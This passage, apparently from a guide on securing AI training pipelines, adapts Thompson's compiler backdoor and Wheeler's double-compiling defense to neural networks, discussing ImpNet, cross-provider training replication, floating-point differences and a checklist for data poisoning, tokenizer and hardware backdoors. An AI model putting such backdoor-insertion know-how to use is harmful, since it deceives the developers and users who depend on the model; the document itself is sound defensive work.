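A developer who reads every line of the design and the training code still has to trust the tools that run them. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this argument in 1984 about compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for a machine. He described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login. Whenever it translates a new version of itself, it copies this behaviour into the new version. Reading the code of either program won't reveal the backdoor, because the human-written code is clean. Rebuilding both programs from that code with this compiler brings the backdoor back.

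Langford and colleagues apply Thompson's argument to training from scratch, which is also a way of rebuilding. They cite ImpNet, an attack in which a compiler for neural networks inserts the backdoor.

The security researcher David Wheeler later developed a reply to Thompson that uses a second, independent compiler:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's written code with the independent compiler. This gives a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, although its machine instructions will differ.
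2. Use the new compiler to translate the same written code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from that code.

If the two match, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies, unless both compilers contain the same trick. Wheeler's test doesn't show that the source code itself is harmless.

A developer could test a training run in a similar way by giving the same design, data, code and seed to two companies that don't cooperate. Childress and colleagues describe doing this with cloud providers and comparing the checkpoints each one saves. If one provider interferes with training, its weights should differ from the other's from that point on. Matching weights would be good evidence that both followed the recipe. But a fault in the recipe, such as a poisoned document or a backdoor in the design, would be in both copies.

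Exact matches are also harder to get in training than in compiling. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips and programs add in different orders, and the differences can grow over a long run. The two providers may need the same chips and software to produce identical weights, but then they could share the same compromised tool. If they use different tools, the developer has to allow for small differences, and a small amount of tampering might be mistaken for one of them. Repeating only short stretches between checkpoints would help, because it gives the differences less time to grow and takes less computation than a whole second run.

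If the developer trains a second model with a new seed and independently written code, its weights will not resemble those of the first, even if nobody tampered with either run. The developer can therefore compare only how the two models behave. This comparison can help to trace a bias, but not a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

The bank could still get some protection by sending every loan application to two independently trained classifiers and having a person review the disagreements. An applicant with a secret pattern would have to get past both. If each classifier is right 95% of the time, they disagree on at most 10% of ordinary applications. This wouldn't work for the coding model, since two models seldom write the same program even when neither has been tampered with.

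### What to replace or check besides the weights

A developer who distrusts the publisher of some weights should begin with the other files from the same publisher, because whoever tampered with the weights could have tampered with those too. The full list is longer:

- Design: write it afresh from the published description, or take it from a source unconnected with the suspect weights. Trace everything that reads the raw input or the final output.
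- Files that come with the model: replace the chat template and settings, and examine the tokenizer before reusing it.
- Training data: check web text, and any text or scores from older models, for poisoned documents and inherited traits, and keep a copy that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- Order of the data: shuffle the examples with trusted code and record the order.
- Random numbers: choose the seed and generate the starting weights independently of the old model's maker.
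- Training code: have someone who didn't write it review the loss function, the code that loads the data, and every step that changes an example before the model sees it.
- Compilers and conversion tools: compare the network that will actually run with the original design, after all conversion and compression.
- Machines: if another company does the training, repeat some stretches between checkpoints elsewhere. Researchers have also planted backdoors through hardware, which a repeat on the same kind of chip might not reveal.
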